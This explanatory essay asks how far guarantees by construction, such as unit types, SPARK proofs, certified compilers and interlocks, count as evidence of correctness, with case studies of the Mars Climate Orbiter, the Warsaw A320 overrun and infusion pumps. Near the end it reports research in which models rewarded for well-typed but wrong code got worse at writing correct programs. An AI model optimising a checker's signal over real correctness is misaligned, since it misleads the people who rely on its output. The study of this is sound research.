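# Guarantees by construction as evidence of correctness in safety-critical software and AI components

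## Guarantees, correctness and evidence: the basic terms

A guarantee by construction is a property that every permitted version or run of a system has because of how engineers built it, so nobody has to check the cases one by one. A compiler gives such a guarantee when it rejects any program with mismatched units. So does an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action unless a sensed condition holds, such as a switch that cuts the power to a machine while its door is open. These guarantees matter most in safety-critical software, where a failure can injure or kill people. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, radiotherapy machines and, more recently, products in which a trained AI model proposes or makes decisions. Before such a system enters service, its makers usually have to persuade an authority that it is safe enough. They would like the guarantee to count as evidence,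 but engineers disagree about how much weight it should have.

A team might write the ground software for a spacecraft in a language whose types include units of measurement. Once the compiler has proved that no component can pass a value to another in the wrong unit, someone at the safety review might cite this proof as evidence that the software is correct.

The proof excludes a serious kind of mistake. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss of that spacecraft to thruster data in pound-seconds where the interface document required newton-seconds, a factor of 4.45. Small errors built up in the trajectory estimate over nine months, and the orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. A unit check would have prevented this if it had covered the file that carried the data between programs. But the board also listed eight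 contributing causes that no compiler could have addressed, including a navigation team that was too small and did not know the spacecraft, and a course correction that nobody carried out. Whether the proof shows that the software is correct depends on the meaning of "correct", which is narrower in this field than in ordinary speech.

### What the words mean

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) defines a requirement as a property that people want in the physical world, such as that a radiotherapy machine must not give a patient an overdose. A specification describes what the software does at its own boundary, such as sending a particular signal to the beam controller when the operator enters a particular input. Software that meets its specification fulfils the requirement only if certain assumptions about the world also hold, for example that the beam hardware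 follows its commands within a tolerance and that the patient lies still. The Council took these definitions from the work of Michael Jackson and admits that they are not conventional. Many engineering documents call both things requirements. The phrase "stated requirements" covers whatever the developers received in writing.

Software is correct if it meets its stated requirements. Those requirements are valid if they are the right ones for safe use in the real world. If an infusion pump is required to deliver 5 millilitres an hour and its program delivers that rate, the program is correct, but the requirement is invalid if that rate harms the patient.

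An accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993 shows that software can meet its specification and still violate the requirement behind it. The software of an Airbus A320 kept reverse thrust disabled until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which its designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed in heavy wind and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust engaged. It then overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one pilot died. The National Research Council judged that the software met its specification flawlessly. However, the requirement was to disable reverse thrust only in the air, and the designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft with uncompressed landing gear must be airborne. The official inquiry blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, though it also noted the software's deficiencies. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges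 In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reserves the word "perfect" for software that would satisfy even the requirements that should have been written, and so would never suffer a safety failure however long it was used.

Verification checks whether a system has given properties, for instance by running a thousand inputs through the pump program and comparing the results with the document. Validation checks the document itself, for instance by asking clinicians whether 5 millilitres is a safe rate. Both definitions follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which also distinguishes faults from failures. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. A fault is the cause of a failure and may lie dormant for years before something activates it. A failure class is a set of failures of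 one kind, such as all unit mix-ups or all memory accesses outside a program's bounds.

A sound analysis never declares a property true when it may be false, though it may raise false alarms. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) gives a small example from SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that Amey's employer, Praxis Critical Systems, developed for critical software. A function had to decide whether a cockpit bell should ring for each of three kinds of alert: warning, caution and advisory. The programmer forgot caution, so for that alert the function returned whatever value was in memory. That value usually meant "ring the bell", which was the right answer, so tests tended to pass. The example is a simplified version of a real error that a week of ordinary testing had failed to find. After the team converted the module to SPARK, the analysis tool found a path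 on which the result might be undefined. The whole search took 20 minutes.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. In an example from the National Research Council, part of such a case could be the argument that a device's radiation will never exceed a given intensity because a mechanical interlock limits the beam, with extensive tests to show that the interlock works. Here a guarantee by construction serves as evidence, and the tests support it. An integrity level sets the rigour that a component needs according to the harm its failure could cause. Aviation uses levels A to E, with A for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing; railways use levels 1 to 4, and medical software has classes A to C.

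### Three ways to have a property

The spacecraft team could guard against unit mix-ups in three ways. It could encode units in the program's types, so that a version with a mix-up cannot be built. This is a guarantee by construction, a term that also covers mechanisms that make a faulty act impossible. Or the team could write everything in plain numbers and look for mix-ups afterwards by review, analysis or test. Or the receiving program could check incoming numbers during the mission and reject any that are physically impossible.

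Guarantees by construction, analysis and testing, and run-time detection provide different kinds of evidence. A guarantee by construction rests on the method or tool, and it carries over to the next version as long as the team keeps using that method or tool. Analysis and test results apply to the version examined and may no longer hold after the code changes. Run-time detection leaves the fault in place, so the designers also need to give the system a safe response when it detects a problem. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction between fault prevention, fault removal and fault tolerance, but real mechanisms do not always fit into just one of these categories.

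A strongly typed language is the standard example of construction, but even here the taxonomy is not clear-cut, since Avižienis and colleagues list such languages under prevention and compiler checks under verification. A type check analyzes a program that has already been written, as verification does, but it counts as prevention because a program that fails the check never runs. In SPARK, a program that fails the check can still run, because every SPARK program is also legal Ada. Any standard Ada compiler will translate the bell function despite its missing case. SPARK's guarantee therefore holds by construction only if the project refuses to release code that the separate SPARK tool has rejected.

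Proved refinement from specification to code is the clearest case of construction. Developers start from a formal specification and transform it in small steps, each following a rule that guarantees the result still satisfies the original. The finished code therefore satisfies the whole functional specification, which is a much stronger property than the absence of one class of failure. Ter Beek (2018) extends the idea to "X-by-construction", in which refinement secures some other property, such as security, reliability or a limit on energy use. Developers who write the code first and prove it afterwards may end up with the same theorem, but they reach it by analysis. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes an example of such analysis, a tool called Accord that built machine-checked assurance cases for existing C libraries.

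Memory partitioning is a borderline case between a guarantee by construction and error detection. When several programs share one computer, the hardware and operating system stop each program from writing into the others' memory. For the program whose memory is protected, this is a guarantee by construction, because the bad write never happens. But the hardware prevents the write by checking accesses as the programs run, so Avižienis and colleagues classify memory access protection as a means of error detection. The program that attempted the write still contains its fault, and the designers still have to decide what happens to that program next.

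A code generator, which turns a diagram or model into source code, is borderline for another reason. Every program it produces shares any good practices its makers built into it, but also repeats their mistakes. The National Research Council advises developers to be especially wary of generators whose behaviour they understand poorly. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes one way to strengthen the chain from model to machine code, on a control platform for nuclear plants. A generator writes C code, which the CompCert compiler turns into machine code. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its transformations preserve the meaning of the program. The proof covers the compilation of the C code but not its generation, and it relies on a trusted base, the set of things that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold.

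A mechanical interlock guarantees by construction only that a specific act is impossible. If a bolt holds the door of a treatment room shut while the beam is on, nobody can walk in, but the software may still issue a wrong command to open the door. An interlock that depends on a sensor and a relay instead of the shape of the metal works by detecting a condition at run time, so a false reading can defeat it.

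A software range check rejects values outside their permitted limits, which makes it a form of run-time detection. That classification can change if developers prove that the limits are never violated. Amey describes how they can use SPARK to prove that a program is free from run-time errors, including these violations. The check then has no violations to detect, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers have also begun to combine guarantees by construction with run-time verification deliberately, as ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues propose in *X-by-Construction Meets Runtime Verification*.

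### Two answers to the question

Some argue that a system that is correct by construction needs little further evidence of correctness. They reason that if every step from specification to code preserves meaning, no step can introduce a coding error, so a large test campaign afterwards mostly confirms what is already known. *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) proposed a fifteen-year research programme "toward the construction of error-free software systems". At Praxis, Anthony Hall and colleagues turned correctness by construction into a commercial method, and *Correctness by Construction*, a page on Hall's own website, reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code.

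The best-known industrial case for this view is the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. Amey reports that Lockheed wrote its main mission software in SPARK from semi-formal specifications, and that the formal testing for Level A, the most demanding level in aviation, then cost less than a fifth of the industry norm because so few errors were left to find. A later review for the British Ministry of Defence compared the aircraft's subsystems and found that SPARK code had a tenth of the residual errors of full Ada code, which in turn had a tenth of those of C code. Amey's company had a commercial interest in SPARK, and the subsystems came from different subcontractors with different methods, so the whole difference can't be credited to the language, but it is hard to explain SPARK's advantage without it. Airbus has gone further. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), it replaced traditional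 unit testing of safety-critical avionics code with "unit proof", starting with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350.

The rival view is that a guarantee by construction rules out one kind of failure and is no evidence about the rest. Suppose the programmer of the bell function had remembered the caution alert and written "do not ring". Every path would then have had a defined value, and the same analysis would have passed the function even though it would now have been wrong every time. To catch that error, somebody has to specify what the bell should do and prove that the code does it, which is a separate and usually harder task. The work on C libraries supports this view. *Function Contracts and Beyond* records memory safety for all its benchmark cases, but functional correctness for only two groups of them, a data structure for searching and a digital signature scheme. Even the memory-safety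 proofs hold only for calls that meet the stated preconditions, and they depend on external assumptions.

Adherents of this view also point to the causes of accidents. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that improper requirements cause essentially all failures of flight software and that programming errors cause none. If that is right, a method that perfects the step from specification to code improves a part of development that already works.

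This last argument is weaker than it seems. The same British review found significant, potentially safety-critical errors in C-130J code that had already passed Level A. Both findings can be true, because a dormant fault in the code may never appear in an incident report and, as Rushby himself notes, manufacturers do not publish their internal data. His evidence also comes from an industry that spends enormous sums on removing coding errors by other means, so it gives little basis for judging the value of a guarantee to a developer who cannot spend as much.

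The two schools agree on more than their slogans suggest. The first school requires a guarantee that covers the whole specification, and a proof about units covers far less, so neither school would let the spacecraft team call its software correct on that evidence. Nor does the first school claim that proof makes the requirements valid; Amey credits Lockheed's success partly to its emphasis on capturing requirements. The schools disagree mainly about how much testing a team may drop once it has a strong proof. The National Research Council would drop very little. It calls testing indispensable even for software with a mathematical proof of correctness, because analysis relies on assumptions about the underlying machine that may be false, though it concedes that unit tests may add little where developers work from a formal specification and use static analysis. Some recent work treats choosing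 between proofs and tests as a mistake. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes a tool called Proof2Test that turns a failed proof into a test, which programmers can run to see what went wrong and keep for later versions.

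## What a type-safe interface shows and what it leaves open

The proof about the spacecraft's units relies on types. A type is the kind of value an expression can produce, such as an integer, a truth value or a force in newtons. A type-safe interface is a boundary between components where the compiler rejects values of the wrong type. Theorists have defined this guarantee precisely, and it is narrower than their best-known slogan suggests.

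### What "wrong" means

In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), Milner proved that well-typed programs in a small functional language cannot "go wrong". He gave every program a mathematical meaning and used a special value, "wrong", for type errors at run time. His examples of these errors were adding an integer to a truth value and applying an integer as if it were a function. As Siek explains in *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* (2017), the theorem shows that a program that obeys the type rules never has this value as its meaning.

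Textbooks now usually prove type safety by a method from Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. It treats a running program as an expression that changes one step at a time, so that (1 + 2) + 4 becomes 3 + 4 and then 7. Write e : τ for "expression e has type τ" and e ↦ e′ for "e turns into e′ in one step". The proof then has two parts, which Kavvos, in *Type Safety*, states as follows:

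- Preservation: if e : τ and e ↦ e′, then e′ : τ.
- Progress: if e : τ, then either e is a value or e ↦ e′ for some e′.

The expression 1 + true is not a finished value, and it cannot take a step because no rule defines how to add a number to a truth value. Such an expression is "stuck", the modern counterpart of Milner's "wrong". A well-typed program keeps its type after every step (preservation), and an expression with a type is never stuck (progress). A well-typed program therefore either ends in a value of that type or runs forever.

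So a program that loops forever has not gone wrong in this sense. In most languages, the same is true of a program that divides by zero or reads past the end of an array, because language designers treat these events as defined errors and word the progress theorem to allow for them. In Ada, for example, an index outside an array's bounds raises an exception at run time, according to AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a compiler vendor's guide for avionics developers.

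The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final value is correct. A function that subtracts two integers has the same type as one that adds them, so the compiler won't detect when a programmer confuses the two. A replacement component can likewise have the same types as the original but behave differently, which is why avionics guidance has extra rules for substituting one type for another. Milner did not claim that type checking ensures correct results. After nearly two years of use, he called his type checker "a valuable filter which traps a significant proportion of programming errors".

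The type checker also rejects some harmless programs, so a type error does not prove that the program would have failed. Milner describes a function that applies another function to each of two arguments and returns both results. Using it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words in one call would be safe, but his system rejects that call because the two lists have different types.

### Behaviours, failure classes and requirements

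Let B be the set of all behaviours that a program can produce, where a behaviour is one run with its inputs and outputs. Let C be the set of behaviours without a given class of failure, such as unit mix-ups, and let R be the set of behaviours that meet the stated requirements. Type safety guarantees that B ⊆ C, meaning that no behaviour of the program contains a failure of that class, while correctness requires that B ⊆ R.

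Often R ⊆ C, because any run with a failure of this class would also violate the requirements. The guarantee is then necessary for correctness, since B ⊆ R implies B ⊆ C. It is not sufficient, because C usually contains many behaviours outside R and the program may produce some of them. Inferring correctness from the guarantee alone requires C ⊆ R. If a project guarantees several properties, C₁ to Cₙ, they must together imply the requirements, that is, C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ⊆ R.

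Sometimes the guarantee is not necessary. A program might mix up two units in a number it computes but never uses and still meet every requirement, so in this case R is not contained in C.

A program that does nothing is a useful test of any proposed guarantee. An infusion pump whose motor never starts will never confuse two units or give an overdose. It satisfies every property of the form "nothing bad happens", which theorists call a safety property. But the requirement that the pump deliver a drug is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen, and this pump fails it. Its only behaviour lies in C and outside R. The pump is also unsafe in the ordinary sense for a patient who depends on the drug.

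Proofs about software libraries can be empty in the same way, as *Function Contracts and Beyond* discusses for Accord, the tool that builds assurance cases for C libraries. Accord writes a protocol of permitted calls and proves that every client that follows it is safe. If the protocol's conditions are so strict that they permit no calls, the theorem is true but useless. Accord therefore also constructs a sample run that uses every function in the protocol and proves that the conditions at each step can hold. A human reviewer still has to judge whether the protocol covers the uses the library's designers intended.

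Even when a guarantee is not sufficient, it can make correctness more likely. If R ⊆ C, then

P(correct | free of the failure class) = P(correct) / P(free of the failure class).

Suppose that 60% of comparable programs are correct and 95% are free of unit mix-ups. Learning that a program has no unit mix-ups raises the probability that it is correct from 60% to about 63%. If only 75% were free of them, the same information would raise it to 80%. The gain depends on how common the excluded type of failure is among comparable programs, and a more rigorous proof cannot raise it further.

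### An infusion pump with unit types

Suppose a clinician orders 10 milligrams of a drug per hour, and the label on the bag says 5 milligrams per millilitre. The pump controls volume, so its program has to divide:

10 mg/h ÷ 5 mg/mL = 2 mL/h.

If the program sends the number 10 to the motor instead, the patient receives 10 mL/h, which delivers 50 mg/h, five times the order. The compiler accepts this program if both rates are plain numbers. With unit types, the compiler rejects it because the order is in mg/h and the motor's interface accepts only mL/h.

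AdaCore describes two ways to do this in Ada. Programmers can declare separate types, such as Miles and Kilometers, and the compiler rejects code that adds them or assigns one to the other. However, programmers must then define every permitted combination by hand, such as a distance divided by a time. AdaCore's compiler therefore also lets programmers give a quantity an exponent for each base unit, and division subtracts the exponents. If volume is a base unit in the pump's software, a dose rate has exponents of 1 for mass and −1 for time, and a concentration has 1 for mass and −1 for volume. Their quotient has 1 for volume and −1 for time, which matches the motor's input. If the programmer multiplies instead of dividing, the exponents don't match and the compiler reports an error.

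Both methods can miss errors. Ada permits explicit conversions between any two numeric types, so a programmer who wants to get rid of the type error can relabel 10 mg/h as 10 mL/h. Exponents alone do not record scale. Micrograms and milligrams are both units of mass, and the pound-seconds and newton-seconds whose mix-up led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter are both units of impulse. To catch that mix-up, the types would have to distinguish units as well as dimensions.

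Other mistakes get past even perfect unit types:

| Mistake | Flow rate | Drug delivered | Unit types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 mL/h | 10 mg/h | accept |
| The program sends the dose as a flow rate | 10 mL/h | 50 mg/h | reject |
| The program uses the previous bag's concentration, 2 mg/mL | 5 mL/h | 25 mg/h | accept |
| The bag really holds 10 mg/mL | 2 mL/h | 20 mg/h | accept |
| The patient needs 1 mg/h, and the clinician orders 10 | 2 mL/h | 10 mg/h | accept |

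Using the old concentration is an ordinary programming error. Every unit matches, but the software does not meet its requirements. In the last two rows the software is correct, assuming it was not required to measure the bag's contents or question the order. It computes the right flow rate from the information it has, but the patient still gets the wrong dose.

### Stronger types

Developers can narrow C to bring it closer to R, and a range type is a simple way to start. If the pump's flow type allowed at most 8 mL/h, it would exclude the 10 mL/h from the unit mix-up, even after a careless conversion, but not the 5 mL/h from the old concentration. Where the compiler cannot tell whether a value will be in range, Ada checks it at run time.

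State-dependent types, also known as typestate, restrict the order of operations. Loading a new bag could put the pump into an "unconfirmed" state, in which the compiler would not allow a call to the start function. A program that omitted the prompt for the new concentration would then fail to compile. But the type only ensures that the program includes the prompt, and a nurse can still confirm a number without reading the label.

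A contract goes further by specifying what must be true before a function is called (the precondition) and what will be true afterwards (the postcondition). For the pump, the postcondition could be that the flow rate times the current bag's concentration equals the ordered dose. A proof that the function meets this contract would rule out using the old concentration or making any other error in the calculation.

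Proving that code meets a weak contract may show very little, though. *Function Contracts and Beyond* gives the example of a function that adds an element to a list. The initial contract required only that a valid list exist after the call. The function provably met it, but so would a function that discarded the new element. The revised contract requires the result to be the old list with the new element at the front. AdaCore gives a similar example of a procedure that must sort an array from smallest to largest. If the contract requires only that the result be in order, a procedure that overwrites every element with zero will satisfy it, so the contract must also require the result to contain the same elements as before.

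AdaCore and the defence company Thales have arranged such guarantees into five levels for SPARK, the restricted form of Ada that caught the missing case in the cockpit bell function:

| Level | What the project establishes | Example in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within SPARK, which excludes features that make analysis unreliable | The tools can analyse the program |
| Bronze | No variable is read before it has a value, and data flows only as declared | No flow rate comes from leftover memory |
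| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow, division by zero or a value out of range | No division by a concentration of zero |
| Gold | Selected key properties hold | The flow never exceeds the limit for the drug |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional specification | The flow rate always matches the order and the recorded concentration, and every other specified function is right |

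Up to the silver level, the tools check for predefined failures such as division by zero. From gold upwards, people have to specify what the program should do. This takes more work, and AdaCore and Thales recommend silver as the default for critical software and the two highest levels only for selected parts.

Stone establishes almost nothing about B, while bronze and silver each exclude some failure classes. Gold adds properties that the developers choose because they matter for safety or security. At platinum, C has shrunk to R, at least as the developers wrote R down, and the guarantee amounts to correctness. It still depends on the proof tool and the compiler being free of relevant errors. The bag could still have the wrong contents, or the order could be wrong for the patient.

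### What projects prove in practice

*Function Contracts and Beyond* covers seven C implementations: a linked list, two versions of a red-black tree (a search structure), an encryption module from an operating system for small devices, and three modules from the cryptographic library openHiTLS. Together they contain 259 functions and 6,626 lines of C, and the proofs run to about 500,000 lines. Language models wrote the contracts and proofs. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, so a faulty proof from a model could not be accepted. People then reviewed whether the contracts expressed the intended requirements.

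The memory-safety proofs cover all 259 functions, but the two cases with proofs of functional correctness, one of the red-black trees and the signature scheme ML-DSA, contain only 64 of them. The researchers selected the properties for each case, so this does not mean that the other five libraries are faulty or that attempts to prove them correct failed. A more likely explanation is the extra effort that proofs of functional correctness require. The red-black tree proved only to be memory-safe needed 17,531 lines of proof for 287 lines of C, while the one also proved functionally correct needed 30,096 lines for 226. This comparison is only rough, because the two programs differ and different models worked on them.

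Even a proof of "functional correctness" can guarantee less than the term suggests. For ML-DSA, Accord proved that whenever the C code accepts a signature, the mathematical definition accepts it too. The code may still reject a signature that the definition accepts, for example when the computer runs out of memory. A verification function that rejected every signature would also satisfy the proved statement. The proofs also do not show that signing ever finishes.

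A precondition can hide a bug, as one did in an older version of another openHiTLS module. Accord generated a contract that required callers to choose the algorithm before supplying a buffer of random bytes. The function's own proof did not need this restriction, and a reviewer's question about it revealed that the library accepted the calls in the opposite order and could then read past the end of the buffer. With the precondition in place, the guarantee would have held for every permitted sequence of calls while the bug remained in the code. The library's maintainers have since fixed the bug.

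### How much type checking alone adds

Experiments on code written by language models allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can give the same model the same tasks with and without type checking. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks types while the model writes. A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens. After the model proposes each token, the system checks whether the unfinished program can still become well-typed. If it can't, the system discards the token and tries another. In one example, a model was about to pass a number to a TypeScript function that takes text. The system blocked this, and the model converted the number to text first.

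The team tested six openly available models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from scratch or translated them from Python, compilation errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The proportion of programs that passed all their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations. For the smallest model on HumanEval, the pass rate for new programs went from 29.1% to 30.2%. When the models had to repair programs that did not compile, the relative increase in the pass rate was 37.0%.

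These results are to be expected from the probability formula. None of the programs in the repair task compile at first, mostly because of type errors, so removing such errors can help a lot. Most new programs already compile, and their remaining faults are of other kinds.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a replication by Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, provides further figures. On HumanEval without any constraint, 91.8% of the smallest model's programs compiled and 35.7% passed the tests. A program that does not compile cannot pass, so about 39% of the programs that compiled passed. For the best model, 98.1% compiled and 82.3% passed, which is about 84% of those that compiled. Knowing that a program compiles therefore raises the probability that it passes by about three percentage points for the smallest model and less than two for the best.

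The replication also found that forcing a model to write well-typed code can make the code worse. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the models passed significantly more tests without the constraint than with it. On HumanEval, the best model passed 82.3% without it and 72.3% with it. The two studies probably got different results because they applied the constraint differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to replace those that didn't, so it could hardly make the results worse. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the first token.

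The type checker covers only part of TypeScript. The smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that the real compiler accepted, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them. One of these called a function, isPalindrome, and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. When the checker constrained its output, the model wrote "is", could not complete the name, and instead called the built-in function isNaN, which tests whether a value is not a number, so the program was well-typed but wrong. In a simpler language, where a checker could cover the complete syntax, the constraint improved the results, by up to 54% for a small model.

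Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models further, rewarding every program that passed the TypeScript checker, whether or not its results were correct. The smaller model's programs compiled more often afterwards. But when it wrote HumanEval programs without the constraint, the proportion that passed the tests fell by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute this drop to rewarding programs that were well-typed but wrong.

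## What an interlock shows and what it leaves open

Unlike a type checker, which checks a program before it runs, an interlock works while the system is running. It permits an action a only if a condition p holds of the sensed state s. For example, the interlock on a treatment room permits the beam only if the door switch reads "closed". Railway interlocking permits a signal to clear only if no other train holds a conflicting route.

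The rule is a ⇒ p(s), which means that the action a happens only when the sensor readings s indicate that the condition holds. But the people in and around the machine need a ⇒ W, where W means that the condition actually holds, for example that nobody is in the room. The chain from W to the action has four links, and each can fail separately.

| Link | Treatment-room door | Reverse thrust on an Airbus A320 | Example of a failure |
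|---|---|---|---|
| Real condition | Nobody is in the room | The aircraft is on the ground | Someone stays inside when the door closes |
| Sensor reading | The door switch reads "closed" | Switches on both main landing-gear legs read "compressed" | A bent switch reads "closed" with the door open |
| Rule | Beam only if the switch reads "closed" | Reverse thrust only if both legs read "compressed" | A programmer inverts the test |
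| Actuator | A relay connects the power | The reverser doors unlock and open | The relay's contacts weld together |

The guarantee by construction covers the rule. A proof, or a complete check of a simple enough circuit, can establish that only a reading of "closed" can lead to a command to switch on the beam. Sometimes the guarantee extends to the actuator, as when a steel bolt blocks the movement. It does not cover the first two links, because whether a closed switch means an empty room depends on wear, wiring and people. The National Research Council divides the evidence in the same way, using theorem proving to show that code meets its specification and testing to show that assumptions about the environment hold. In its radiotherapy example, the property is that an emergency button turns off the beam within 10 milliseconds, and the assumption is that the mechanical beam stop works.

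### Permitting errors and blocking errors

An interlock makes a permitting error if it allows the action when W is false. It makes a blocking error if it blocks the action when W is true and somebody needs it. The rule is an "only if" condition, not an "if" condition, so it doesn't require the interlock to ever permit the action. An interlock that always refuses satisfies the rule, like the infusion pump whose motor never starts.

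An interlock can wrongly permit an action or wrongly block it, and designers can often reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose an aircraft has two ground switches that fail independently. Each misses one real touchdown in 1,000 and gives a false signal in one of every 1,000 checks in the air. An interlock that requires both signals will wrongly permit the action in one check in a million, but will wrongly block it in about two landings in 1,000. If it accepts either signal, it will wrongly permit the action in about two checks in 1,000 and wrongly block it in one landing in a million.

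The choice is easiest where the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without harm, such as a stopped train or a radiotherapy beam that is switched off. A wrong refusal then causes little more than a delay, so designers can require several readings and arrange the equipment so that a broken wire or a power cut also blocks the action. Even these states are safe only in some contexts, since stopping a train in a burning tunnel could endanger its passengers.

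An aircraft on its landing roll has no such state. Its ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and its reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight and urgently needed a few seconds later, so deploying them too early or blocking them after touchdown can kill. For a short time the crew can still abandon the landing and climb away, which pilots call a go-around. But under the A320 procedures in force in 2022, the crew had to complete the landing once they had selected reverse thrust, so they gave up the go-around before knowing whether the interlock would let the reversers deploy.

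### The landing at Warsaw

The accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, in which the software of a Lufthansa A320 met its specification, was a blocking error. The Polish investigation report, in a transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions for each means of braking:

- The ground spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
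- The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Each needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
- The wheel brakes did not use these conditions, but they needed the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a computed reference speed.

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. The wind reports from the ground were out of date. The flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at the start of touchdown, above the limit of 10. The pilot had also lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first.

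| Seconds after first contact | Event | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main leg registers contact | 770 | 170 |
| 3 | Nose leg registers contact | 1,028 | 164 |
| 4 | Reverser levers at full | 1,113 | 164 |
| 9 | Left main leg registers contact and the interlocks release | 1,525 | 154 |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 | 148 |
| about 13 | Wheel brakes begin to work | 1,830 | 136 |
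| 14 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 | 132 |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 | 72 |

The interlock therefore blocked the spoilers for nine seconds after the aircraft first touched the runway, and reverse thrust for about five seconds after the pilots selected it. In those nine seconds the aircraft travelled 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway's length. It hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end of the runway, and a pilot and a passenger died.

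The bank to the right explains only part of the delay, since it had fallen below one degree by the time the nose gear touched down. Leyman (1996), who had once been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, reconstructed the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, partly from his own estimates of the aerodynamic data. He calculated that at an airspeed of 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3, too little to compress two shock absorbers that needed 6.3 tonnes each. Even with the wings level, the release would have come about four seconds late.

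The switches measured weight on the wheels, but the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight as it rolled along the runway. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, was not met either. Standing water and a light load made the tyres aquaplane, so they slid over the water without spinning up. The two conditions used different sensors to measure different quantities, but both depended on the load on the wheels. Multiplying their separate failure rates, as in the example of the two ground switches, would therefore have given a far too optimistic estimate.

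In the rule's notation, p(s) ⇒ W held throughout, because the interlock never released anything in the air. The converse, W ⇒ p(s), failed for several seconds, because in that wind and on that runway the aircraft was on the ground before both legs were compressed. The exact duration is hard to determine, because the recorded touchdown times depend on the same switches and the left tyre may have met the runway before its leg registered contact.

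The investigators blamed the crew and considered that a go-around had been justified and still feasible. Leyman saw little use in isolating a single cause. He calculated that the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, if the only change had been a release triggered by one main leg and the nose leg, as on the later A330 and A340. But it would have stopped after 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, and after about 2,350 metres if the tyres had not aquaplaned.

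Leyman also calculated the design's speed margin. The original logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots in winds that might reach 30 knots. Airbus's own limit of 15 knots left a margin of 8. The interlock's safety therefore depended on how much extra speed an airline's manual allowed, which no proof about the braking software would have covered.

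### What changed, and the opposite error

The Polish investigators asked Airbus to study whether crews could use spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the conditions. Authorities later required a different remedy, phased lift dumping, which partly extends the spoilers once a single main leg is compressed. This reduces lift and lets weight settle on the wheels, which helps meet the condition for everything else. According to Leyman, it also leaves enough performance for a safe go-around.

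The French civil aviation authority (DGAC) acted first. Its *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave operators twelve months to activate the function. The FAA followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), which covered 132 aircraft on the US register and required mechanics to change the wiring at three flight-control computers, at an estimated $1,020 per aircraft. Neither directive mentions Warsaw, though both cite delayed deceleration in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. The rule for reversers seems not to have changed, since Airbus describes them unlocking in a 2022 landing when both main landing gear legs were compressed.

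Accepting one leg's contact as proof of a landing can also be dangerous. In March 2008, as FlightGlobal reported, the left main leg of another Lufthansa A320 briefly touched the runway at Hamburg in a strong crosswind. The flight controls switched to "ground" mode, which halved the aileron movement available through the pilots' sidesticks, and then the aircraft lost contact with the runway. It banked 23 degrees and a wingtip struck the ground. This function was separate from the spoiler interlock, but it also depended on detecting whether the aircraft had landed, and it made the opposite error by treating the aircraft as landed when it was not. German investigators recommended that Airbus aim for a ground mode that engages "only if the aircraft is indeed on the ground". Airbus replied that the reduced control prevents pilots from setting off oscillations during touchdown. A manufacturer cannot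 address both cases by adjusting one threshold, because Warsaw supports a looser condition and Hamburg a stricter one.

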